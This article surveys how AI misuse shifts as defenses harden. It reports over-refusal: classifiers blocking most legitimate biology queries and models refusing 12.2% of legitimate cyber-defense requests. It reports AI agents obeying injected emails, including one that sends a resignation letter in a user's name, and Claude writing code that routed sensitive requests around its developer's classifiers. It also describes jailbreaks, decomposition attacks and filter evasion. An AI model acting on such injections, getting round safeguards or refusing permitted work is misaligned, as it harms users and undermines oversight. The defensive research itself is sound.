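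So attackers have a reason to disguise their requests only where a developer has built strong defenses. Elsewhere, a well-known jailbreak may still work, and the institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The UK AI Security Institute links part of the progress in biology to extra layers of monitoring, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content to allow or block. Anthropic uses a language model to generate examples from this list, then trains the input and output classifiers on them.

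*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested its classifiers against 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

Red-teamers, who try to break a system to test it, spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic put the more lenient version online as a public challenge in February 2025. Within a week, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

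A successor followed in January 2026 and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). On 10 million harmless requests, that would be 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 extra refusals under the 2025 system. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, participants found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

The attacks that worked best against the older classifiers tended to look harmless to the classifier checking them. Some participants in the original red-teaming reworded dangerous questions to sound innocent. Later attacks produced requests or answers that seemed harmless on their own and were harmful only when read together. The 2026 system therefore checks each answer in the context of the conversation. These participants adapted their attacks and could win prizes, so their methods indicate what determined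 people can find rather than what most people try.

Even when the average refusal rate is low, some users may have most of their requests refused. If one request in 2,000 concerned advanced biology and a classifier blocked all of those and nothing else, the overall refusal rate would be only 0.05%. Something similar happened when Anthropic released its more capable Claude Fable 5 in 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said the safeguards were "overly conservative" and blocked most queries related to biology work, according to AIChief, which was relaying a story in The Verge. The older Opus 4.8 usually answered the questions that Fable declined, and did so accurately. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives as it adjusted its classifiers to new threats, according to Fortune (2026).

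### What an AI filter let through

A test of a much simpler filter shows how hardening can change the mix of successful jailbreaks. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, applied eight existing jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to 11 models. They then added a filter, a second copy of the model under attack, that scored each request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless), and they blocked anything below 2. They told the filter that some requests might be harmful but did not describe any particular jailbreak.

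Without the filter, two classes of attack were about equally successful. One conspicuous class, which puts requests into a format that ordinary users rarely use, succeeded 61% of the time, and a class phrased as ordinary questions about history succeeded 57% of the time. On average, the filter let through 2.09% of the conspicuous attacks and 75.09% of the history questions, and their success rates fell to 1.7% and 43%.

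All eight methods show the same pattern. The table separates the three that the paper describes as resembling ordinary queries from the other five.

| Methods | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Share of successes, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that resemble ordinary queries | 42% | 29% | 36% → 85% |
| The other five | 44% | 3% | 64% → 15% |
| All eight | 43% | 13% | |

The researchers sent the same attacks with and without the filter, so the change in the mix of successes came only from which attacks the filter blocked. With the filter, ordinary-looking requests rose from about a third of the successes to more than four-fifths, even though almost a third fewer of them succeeded. Someone who saw only the successes might wrongly conclude that attackers had learned to disguise their requests.

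Xu and colleagues also asked the models to rate how much each method's requests resembled normal ones. Methods with higher ratings generally got past the filter more often. The researchers stress that this association across methods doesn't show that the resemblance caused the difference. The methods also differ in other ways, and nobody checked the models' ratings against human judgment.

Ordinary-looking attacks can sometimes be blocked. For one of the three ordinary-looking methods, the filter passed every request when the filter ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-v3, but only 1% when it ran on GPT-5 or o3. Some of the weaker filters may have been bad at recognizing a thin disguise. A stricter filter might have blocked real questions about history, but the study did not measure how many harmless requests its filter rejected.

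The answers may also have been less useful than the attack success rate suggests. The grader counted an answer as a success if it contained information that someone could plausibly misuse, and the researchers note that such an answer may not be correct or practical. For example, a description of an old criminal method could meet that standard but be little help to a criminal today.

### Biology research on Claude

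Real misuse is harder to study, because only the company running the model can see most of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. Five involve research that could help someone develop biological weapons. Much of this work consists of dual-use requests, whose answers could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, studying how a virus evades the immune system can help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

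| Research | Response of Anthropic's classifiers | Help the user got from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models | Weeks of mostly clerical help from weak models |
| How poxviruses disable immune defenses | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
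| Cataloging and optimizing venom molecules | Largely did not block it | Help building the catalog and the software |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Largely did not block it | Research help and progress reports |

The chikungunya request came through a platform that gave researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers knew that Anthropic's classifiers were frustrating their customers, so if Claude would refuse a request, they sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The developers then built a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

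In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards than Anthropic's stronger models but were much less capable. Anthropic says its safeguards forced the researcher to use these models and greatly limited the help available. That is plausible, but Anthropic is judging its own defenses, and its account doesn't describe failed attempts to use a stronger model.

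The poxvirus case is less reassuring. A user had the much more capable Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis, experiments and statistical plan. The user said the aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifiers did not block the work. But knowing which genes disable immune defenses could also help someone preserve or strengthen those genes.

The venom and toxin projects also got through by design. Anthropic had built its classifiers mainly to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify intent in such work and that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users.

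Not all five are proven weapons work. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it banned several accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

### Scams, influence campaigns and cyberattacks

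Much other misuse involves tasks that a model performs for honest users every day. The Russian influence operators described earlier mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which requires no jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. Millions of people ask for the same help with job applications and emails. The message alone may give a model no way to detect that the sender is lying about who they are.

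Anthropic found a similar problem with a network of more than 20 dating apps that passed off AI personas as real people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for them in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the users thought they were talking to humans. In another case, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, apparently to get around European trade controls, though Anthropic says each request seemed mundane.

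Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to help develop malware, and a similar share had used it to help disguise malicious code or files. Most users don't ask for either, although security researchers sometimes have good reasons to. The accounts with the highest risk scores often looked ordinary in the number and type of techniques they used. They differed in how they combined those techniques into a whole operation, with the AI carrying out many of the steps. Anthropic now uses a program for verified security professionals to handle some higher-risk requests that defenders might also make.

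Open attempts to beat safeguards haven't disappeared either. Some AI companies try to get Claude to reveal its step-by-step reasoning so that they can train their own models on it. Anthropic caught one sending more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Claude's defenses rejected the vast majority, but the company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Spammers test filters in much the same way, and a high failure rate need not discourage attackers who lose little from each failure.

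Attackers can also look legitimate to the systems that monitor accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist spent about a month attacking European political organizations with stolen keys, the codes that let customers' software use an AI model. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. This cover came from the stolen keys and not from how the requests were worded, so a classifier that looks only at wording would not have detected it.

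### How common is misuse without a jailbreak?

Published threat reports can't show which jailbreaks still work, because companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Three of its five biology cases went largely unblocked, but this doesn't mean that 60% of all biological misuse does.

The most legitimate-looking misuse is probably underrepresented among the cases a company finds, just as the most convincing phishing emails are among those people report. But a company that writes about its most interesting investigations may choose subtle operations over common cases of users pasting in old jailbreaks. These biases work in opposite directions, and outsiders can't tell which is larger.

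Google's reports have the same limitation. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. That use could involve many jailbreaks or almost none, because attackers have long used AI to speed up ordinary work, such as organizing data or fixing code, which models may never have refused to do.

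### Selection or a change of approach?

Dual-use requests could therefore make up most successful misuse simply because defenses block more overt requests, even if no attacker changes tactics. Ordinary-looking requests came to dominate this way in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's accounts of the poxvirus, venom and toxin projects don't mention any earlier, more overt request that its classifiers had blocked. The researchers behind those projects may simply have described their work as scientists usually do.

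Some attackers did adapt, though. Google describes one who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised. When Gemini declined, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a security competition, got useful help, and kept using that excuse for several weeks. Google disabled the attacker's assets and used the case to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

Anthropic reports similar changes. The operator of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording after refusals. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. After Claude refused, the propagandist attributed claims to anonymous sources instead.

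Unlike the spam archives, these cases follow the same attacker before and after a refusal. They are good evidence that some attackers switch to more acceptable requests, but a handful of selected examples can't show how often. The chikungunya platform also shows displacement, but it moved sensitive requests to another company's model instead of disguising them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation. One company's refusals can therefore make its own record look better while attackers get the same help from a competitor's model.

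Even when an attacker succeeds after changing approach, the defense may have reduced the harm. In the Central African Republic case, Claude refused to help the propagandist single out named people, who would have been in the most immediate danger. The bird flu researcher got help with data analysis and planning, but from models that could not do expert-level biology.

However, making a request look legitimate does not always make it less useful to an attacker. A scammer who asks for fluent English gets the same help as a legitimate user. An Iranian malware developer had nine in ten openly malicious requests refused, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently once the developer split the work into smaller, harmless-looking tasks, a technique known as a decomposition attack. How much an attacker loses by making a request look harmless depends on whether the request can leave out the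 dangerous part of the task.

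## How have prompt injections changed as AI agents were hardened?

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, so the attacker has to make the attack look like an ordinary email or web page instead of an ordinary user's request. These attacks matter most for AI agents, which can send emails, edit files or click buttons on a user's behalf.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it comes across. Suppose a user asks an agent to handle the morning's email, and a colleague has written that Dana needs the latest budget. The user probably wants the agent to send it. But an attacker could write the same message with a false address for Dana. Because everything arrives as text in one channel, the model has to judge from context which sentences to act on.

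OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a successful attack in a test of Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent. An automated attacker put an email in the user's inbox telling the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter in the user's name.

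OpenAI trained a language model to attack its agent with prompt injections, rewarding it for successful attacks. The model could try an attack on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before submitting it. It found methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed, and OpenAI then trained the agent to resist them. The company expects real attackers to keep adapting, and says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

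### From commands to plausible emails

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an early attack could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include a direct command to AI agents, and models often followed it. As models became less likely to do so, attackers began to use social engineering, the kind of manipulation con artists use on people. OpenAI says the most effective real-world attacks increasingly work this way.

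Its example is an email that outside security researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and lists dull, plausible tasks, one of which is to find an employee's name and address. It then claims that the reader's AI assistant is authorized to submit these details to a compliance system.

The attack worked 50% of the time in a test where the user had asked the agent to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a process for new employees. That request fits the attack unusually well, so the attack would probably work less often on someone who asked for a summary of the news.

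Some companies put a filter between the agent and the outside world to separate malicious text from ordinary text. OpenAI says these filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognizing one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter that receives only the restructuring email can't check whether the meeting took place or the compliance system exists.

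OpenAI is describing what it has seen and has not published counts. It sees many attacks that outsiders don't, and the change it describes resembles the one in phishing. But its claim covers only the most effective attacks, so selection alone could explain much of the change. OpenAI says attackers did respond, which is plausible, but outsiders would need counts of failed attempts of each style to check. The example also comes from security researchers, who look for attacks that still work and may not be typical of criminals.

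### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI assumes that some attacks will deceive the agent, and tries to limit the damage. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, so the company caps the refunds a worker can give instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie.

OpenAI looks for combinations of a source and a sink in AI agent systems. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email or a web page. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to someone else. An attacker needs both, so the developer can protect the user by controlling the sink even when the source looks harmless.

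Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI says the model refuses most of the attempts the company knows of. For the rest, it built a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation about to go to a third party. If the check finds any, ChatGPT either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

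Safe Url can work without detecting that the restructuring email is a lie, but it must recognize private information on its way out, and it sometimes relies on the user to make a good decision when asked. It also makes the attack success rate (ASR) harder to interpret, because an attack that persuades the agent but gets no data out counts as a success only if the test measures deception rather than theft.

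### Are the missed attacks more effective?

OpenAI's account does not necessarily mean that the injections a detector misses are the ones most likely to fool an agent. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three publicly available detectors on 210 injections, each placed in an email or a table. It then ran all 210, including those a detector had caught, against two small open-weight models with no other defense.

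| Detector | Attacks missed | Success on larger model, missed / caught | Success on smaller model, missed / caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 68% | 38% / 46% | 43% / 43% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 56% | 44% / 37% | 41% / 45% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 95% | 42% / 27% | 44% / 18% |

For the first two detectors, missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones. The detector in the last row caught only 11 attacks, so the apparent difference there is weak evidence. Attacks that get past a detector are therefore not always more effective than the ones it catches.

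The larger Prompt-Guard-2 did change the mix in another way. Scams and misinformation made up 29% of the attacks but only 11% of those it missed. The other missed attacks were instructions that look harmless, such as telling the model to translate its answer or add emoji. These instructions still test whether an outsider can redirect the model, but an unwanted emoji does far less damage than a scam. Counting successful attacks in this experiment would therefore understate how much harm the detector prevented.

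The detectors also had trouble with harmless documents. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of them at a setting that had flagged only 1% of ordinary prompts. When Biswas adjusted the detector to flag 1% of the harmless documents, it missed at least 98% of the injections.

Biswas next had a language model reword 91 of the injections as ordinary document text and, for each detector, kept the version it scored as least suspicious. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 59% of the originals and 99% of the reworded versions. But the rewording made the injections less effective. On the smaller target model, the originals succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the versions chosen to evade Prompt-Guard-2 and 19.8% for those chosen to evade ProtectAI-v2.

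An attacker who reworded everything might therefore have done worse overall. Of the 210 original injections, 23% both got past the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and worked on the smaller model, compared with about 15% of the 91 reworded ones. For ProtectAI-v2, the figure fell from 29% to about 16%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks were different samples, and a better rewriter would weaken the attacks less. Still, disguising an attack can make it less effective, which can also lead a spammer to stick with crude messages.

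These findings come from one collection of injections and two models much weaker than current commercial agents. A more capable model might follow a politely worded instruction as readily as a blunt one, in which case disguising an injection would reduce its success rate less.

### What players learned in Tensor Trust

The best direct measurement of how attackers and defenders respond to each other comes from Tensor Trust, the bank-account game described earlier. Chen and colleagues analyzed all 563,349 logged attacks, including about 148,000 that players ran as tests against their own defenses or in a practice area.

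The repairs players made after being robbed worked against the attacks that prompted them. In 218 breaches, the robbed player faced the same family of near-identical attack texts before and after the repair. That family's success rate fell from 54% to 24% against that player, but only from 30% to 28% against everyone else over the same periods.

The repairs also seem to have worked against more than the exact wording of each attack. Across all the repaired breaches, the success rate of the exact text that had robbed the player fell from 86% to 36%. The rate for the whole family fell by about the same proportion, although the family includes that text.

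Players also learned from the attacks they received. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time. To see whether players would have found these attacks anyway, the researchers matched each received attack with up to five others that the player hadn't received and didn't receive in the following two weeks. Other players had sent these in the previous 24 hours to accounts with similar balances and the same language model. Players used only 0.03% of the matched attacks.

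Players rarely copied an attack just because they had seen it. They reused only 0.7% of the attacks that had failed outright against them and about 1% of the near-misses, in which the model began its reply with "access granted" but added other words, so the attacker got nothing. Such selective copying can shift the mix of attempts toward whatever beats current defenses, even if very few people invent new attacks.

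The researchers didn't control who received which attack, when players repaired their defenses or whether attackers came back, so these are associations, not experimental results. The game's 2023 models, mostly GPT-3.5, were much easier to fool than current ones.

A more basic limitation is that Tensor Trust gave attackers almost nothing legitimate to imitate. A defense had to accept the owner's access code and could reject everything else without inconveniencing anyone. The texts players copied most included long blocks of repeated characters and a role-play about a sentient door, which would look strange in a business email. The game is good evidence that attackers copy what works, but it can't show whether they would learn to look like ordinary correspondents.

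### How often do injections work on current agents?

Developers now publish injection success rates for different kinds of agent and numbers of attempts, but usually not for different styles of attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, includes two tests by the security company Gray Swan. The first uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that people wrote in public competitions and that worked on several models. The second uses an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The attacker gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic ran the second test with and without probes, which inspect what the agent reads and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

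| Model | Fixed attacks, 1 attempt | Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Trained attacker, successful attempts (without → with probes) | Trained attacker, scenarios broken out of 40 (without → with probes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% → 2.42% | 31 → 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% → 0.39% | 27 → 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 |

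Fable 5.1 is the safest of the three models against the fixed attacks and is almost immune to them. Against the trained attacker, it does little better than Fable 5 and clearly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

The fixed attacks that still work against Fable 5.1 mostly succeed against agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% for these agents, 0.3% for coding agents and 0.0% for agents that call other software tools. But the trained attacker broke most of the coding scenarios when the probes were off, so a low rate for one type of agent may only mean that the attacks in the test don't suit it.

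Even the trained attacker's successes were spread unevenly across scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 with probes, 2.05% of its attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would break about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke only 18, so the remaining weakness is concentrated in fewer than half of them.

Updating the fixed attacks also made a large difference. In July, The Decoder reported attack success rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 after 15 attempts. By September, the set included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the rates had risen to 4.8% and 6.5%. The new attacks may reflect what competitors had learned since July, or the new scenarios may be harder for the models to defend.

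Older results show how much the number of attempts can matter. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker's success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Anthropic considers 200 attempts generous to the attacker, since real attackers don't usually know the details of their target and risk being caught with each attempt. But it also points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If an agent read each email and had a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker would succeed once on average.

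Agents that browse the web have become much better at resisting prompt injections, largely because of safeguards outside the model. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. According to The Decoder, the rate for its successor, Opus 5, was zero across 129 scenarios. Such results don't prove that an agent is immune. For instance, testers developed the browser attacks in the Fable 5.1 tests against the older Opus 4.7, and an attacker who studied the newer model might find others.

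OpenAI's figures show that hardening can work much better against direct prompt injections than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 3.77% of indirect ones. If attackers tried both equally often, indirect injections would make up almost 99% of the successes. Cross's (2026) *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* gives figures equivalent to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87% for the newer GPT-6 Sol. Direct injections are easier to rule out because they come from the user, and the model can learn never to let the user override the developer. Indirect injections can arrive in emails, and a model that refused to act on anything in an email would be little use as an assistant.

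## Can a defense stop requests that look exactly like legitimate ones?

If a malicious request and a legitimate one are identical in everything a detector can observe, the detector has to treat them the same way. Most attacks are similar to legitimate requests but not identical, and a short proof gives the limit on detection for those cases too.

Take any set of possible requests, work out the share of all attacks that fall in it, and subtract the share of all legitimate requests that do. The largest difference that any set can give is the total variation distance between the two populations. It is 0 if attacks and legitimate requests have exactly the same mix of features, and 1 if they never overlap. The requests that a detector blocks are one such set, so:

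share of attacks caught − false positive rate = share of attacks in the blocked set − share of legitimate requests in the blocked set

≤ total variation distance

A detector that decides partly at random is an average of detectors that don't, so it can't beat the limit either.

Suppose 70% of attacks and 20% of legitimate requests mention passwords, and the detector can observe nothing else. The distance between attacks and legitimate requests is then 0.5. Blocking every request that mentions passwords catches 70% of attacks at a false positive rate of 20%, and no other rule achieves a larger difference between those two rates. If attackers respond by mentioning passwords in only 20% of their requests, as the game-theoretic models predict they might, the distance falls to zero. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% then catches 1% of attacks, the same as blocking 1% of requests at random.

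*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses the same distance to study how well software can distinguish AI writing from human writing, and notes that the result holds for any two populations. Catching 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% requires a distance of at least 0.89. The paper also gives an upper limit for a common detector score, the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random legitimate request. At distance d, the score is at most 1/2 + d − d²/2. When d is 0.2, this limit is 0.68, compared with a score of 0.5 for a coin flip.

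A detector can be useful even when the distance is small. If 30% of attacks contain something that no legitimate user sends, a filter can catch those without blocking legitimate users, even if the other 70% are indistinguishable from ordinary use. The distance also depends on what the defender can observe. Two identical messages may come from a ten-year-old account and one opened this morning. Extra information such as account age can increase the distance and never reduces it.

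### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches half of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 50 true alarms among about 10,049, so only one alarm in 200 is real. People who judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone, and forget how rare attacks are, commit the base-rate fallacy. In general:

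true alarms ÷ false alarms = (attacks ÷ legitimate requests) × (share of attacks caught ÷ false positive rate)

If this detector caught all 100 attacks, about one alarm in 100 would be real. Reducing its false positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, since one alarm in three would then be real even if it still missed half the attacks.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to a small computer network with two intrusions a day among 100,000 recorded events. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, staff would get 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm system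 by the time half its alarms are false.

A service can still use a weak detector to choose which requests get a closer look. But the closer look helps only if it reveals a difference the detector missed, and for some attacks there may be none in the request itself.

### Splitting a harmful task into harmless pieces

In a decomposition attack, the attacker breaks a question that a model would refuse to answer into smaller ones that other people ask for ordinary reasons, then combines the answers elsewhere. No single request or answer breaks a rule, so a defense that judges each request alone can't detect the attack.

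Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that standard jailbreak tests miss such attacks because they check only whether any one answer is forbidden. They propose measuring what the attacker learns. If p₁ and p₂ are the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after the attack:

information leaked = p₂ × log(p₂ ÷ p₁)

A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as one from 10% to 90% if we used the ratio alone. Multiplying by p₂ gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up nearly certain.

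In one experiment, a small model tried to answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry with help from a larger model behind a safety filter. With one of the two small models tested, decomposition leaked 0.95 on biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak. It also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack instead of 1.15. With the same small model, decomposition's advantage on chemistry questions was too small to be statistically reliable. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier than making a weapon.

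Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a defense can't guarantee a limit on this kind of leak without becoming less useful to legitimate users. Attackers and legitimate users use the same facts, so a defense that withholds them from one group withholds them from both.

An attacker can also divide the work between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) note in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. A strong model will do the first, and a weak model with few safeguards can do the second. When the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded about 24% of the time alone and 50% with help from Opus. The strong model's refusals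 worked as intended throughout. These are old models, however, and another model graded the code.

### The same traffic with and without an attacker

A service could stop many decomposition attacks if it knew which requests came from the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the service doesn't know this.

Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of a harmful program. They could belong to three programmers with unrelated projects, or to one attacker who will combine the answers. The wording, the accounts and the order of the requests are the same in both cases, so any defense makes the same decisions in both and can't serve the programmers without also serving the attacker. A smarter model wouldn't help, because it would infer the same things from the requests in both cases.

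The defense could still stop the attacker by blocking just one of the three pieces, at the cost of turning away one programmer. Sun and colleagues work out the best possible trade for an attacker who tries only once. In the simplest version of their test, 91 harmful tasks need 365 pieces in total, and there is one legitimate request for each piece. The share of tasks that succeed is then at least:

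1 − (legitimate requests blocked ÷ 91)

A defense that stops every task must also block 91 of the 365 legitimate requests, or 25%. If it may block only 1% of legitimate requests, it can stop only 4% of the tasks.

For a more realistic test, the researchers collected 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces, along with a large amount of unrelated traffic. They tried ten policies, including one with no defense and one given perfect information about which piece each request supplied. A policy counted as usable if it blocked at most 1% of the legitimate requests for those pieces and at most 0.5% of the unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks within those limits.

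| Policy | Tasks the attacker completed | Matching legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic policy within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Policy with perfect information about each request | 0% | 22.3% |
| Theoretical policy that knows who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last row was a reference point, not one of the ten policies. It shows that the information the policies lack is who will combine the answers. Several policies easily told relevant requests from unrelated traffic. But once the researchers removed a telltale phrase that their own method had added to the legitimate requests, the policies' scores barely distinguished those requests from the attacker's.

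The better results also failed to hold when the attacker could retry. In a setting that favored the defense, one policy stopped every first attempt, but an attacker allowed one retry succeeded about 99% of the time.

The tasks were synthetic programming problems, and the researchers constructed the legitimate requests, so the test doesn't show how often real attackers do this or how many ordinary users ask for the same things. The 1% limit is also a choice. If one legitimate request in 1,000 asked for one of these pieces, blocking 22.3% of them would affect only about 0.02% of all legitimate requests. A service might accept that to prevent a dangerous enough task, although the same few users would keep having their requests blocked.

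### Linking requests to one actor

Sun and colleagues' argument no longer applies if the service can link requests to one actor, if new identities are expensive, or if someone controls what people can do with the answers. Each of these conditions adds information or an obstacle that the attacker can't get around by rewording a request.

Linking helps because small differences add up. If a feature appears in 60% of attackers' requests and 40% of legitimate ones, independently each time, the distance for a single request is 0.2. It rises to 0.69 for 25 requests that the service knows came from one person, and to about 0.96 for 101. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves the general result that the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples from one source accumulate. With decomposition, the combination of requests is also a clue, because few legitimate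 users need every piece of the same harmful task.

A stateful defense judges a request together with earlier ones. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built one that works across accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). It groups similar requests as they arrive and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. They cite a real case in which attackers split an operation against about thirty targets into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic uncovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

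In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and an ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%. With only 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% and the ordinary one 75%, at broadly similar false positive rates. The improvement is modest. At 100 to 1, the new monitor would still refuse about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations while looking for attacks spread over 272 harmful ones. Attacks on a large public service are probably much rarer than in this simulation.

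When Sun and colleagues adapted this design for their test, it blocked nothing within their limits. The two findings are compatible because the tests used different legitimate requests. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general programming and web tasks, so the pieces of an attack had something in common that most other requests lacked. Sun and colleagues gave legitimate users the same needs as the attacker. Real traffic must lie between these two cases, probably closer to one or the other depending on the subject.

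Monitoring across accounts can also catch people who keep trying variations of one jailbreak. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that this monitoring cut the success rates of two standard automated attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. But attacks adapted to the defense succeeded up to 100% of the time in their tests.

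### What refusals cost defenders

If a service can't tell attackers from legitimate users, it can protect itself by refusing both. In cybersecurity, the legitimate users are often trying to stop an attack, and they have to discuss the same malware and flaws as the attackers.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Scale, examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional hackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three AI models refused 12.2% of them overall, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

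| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

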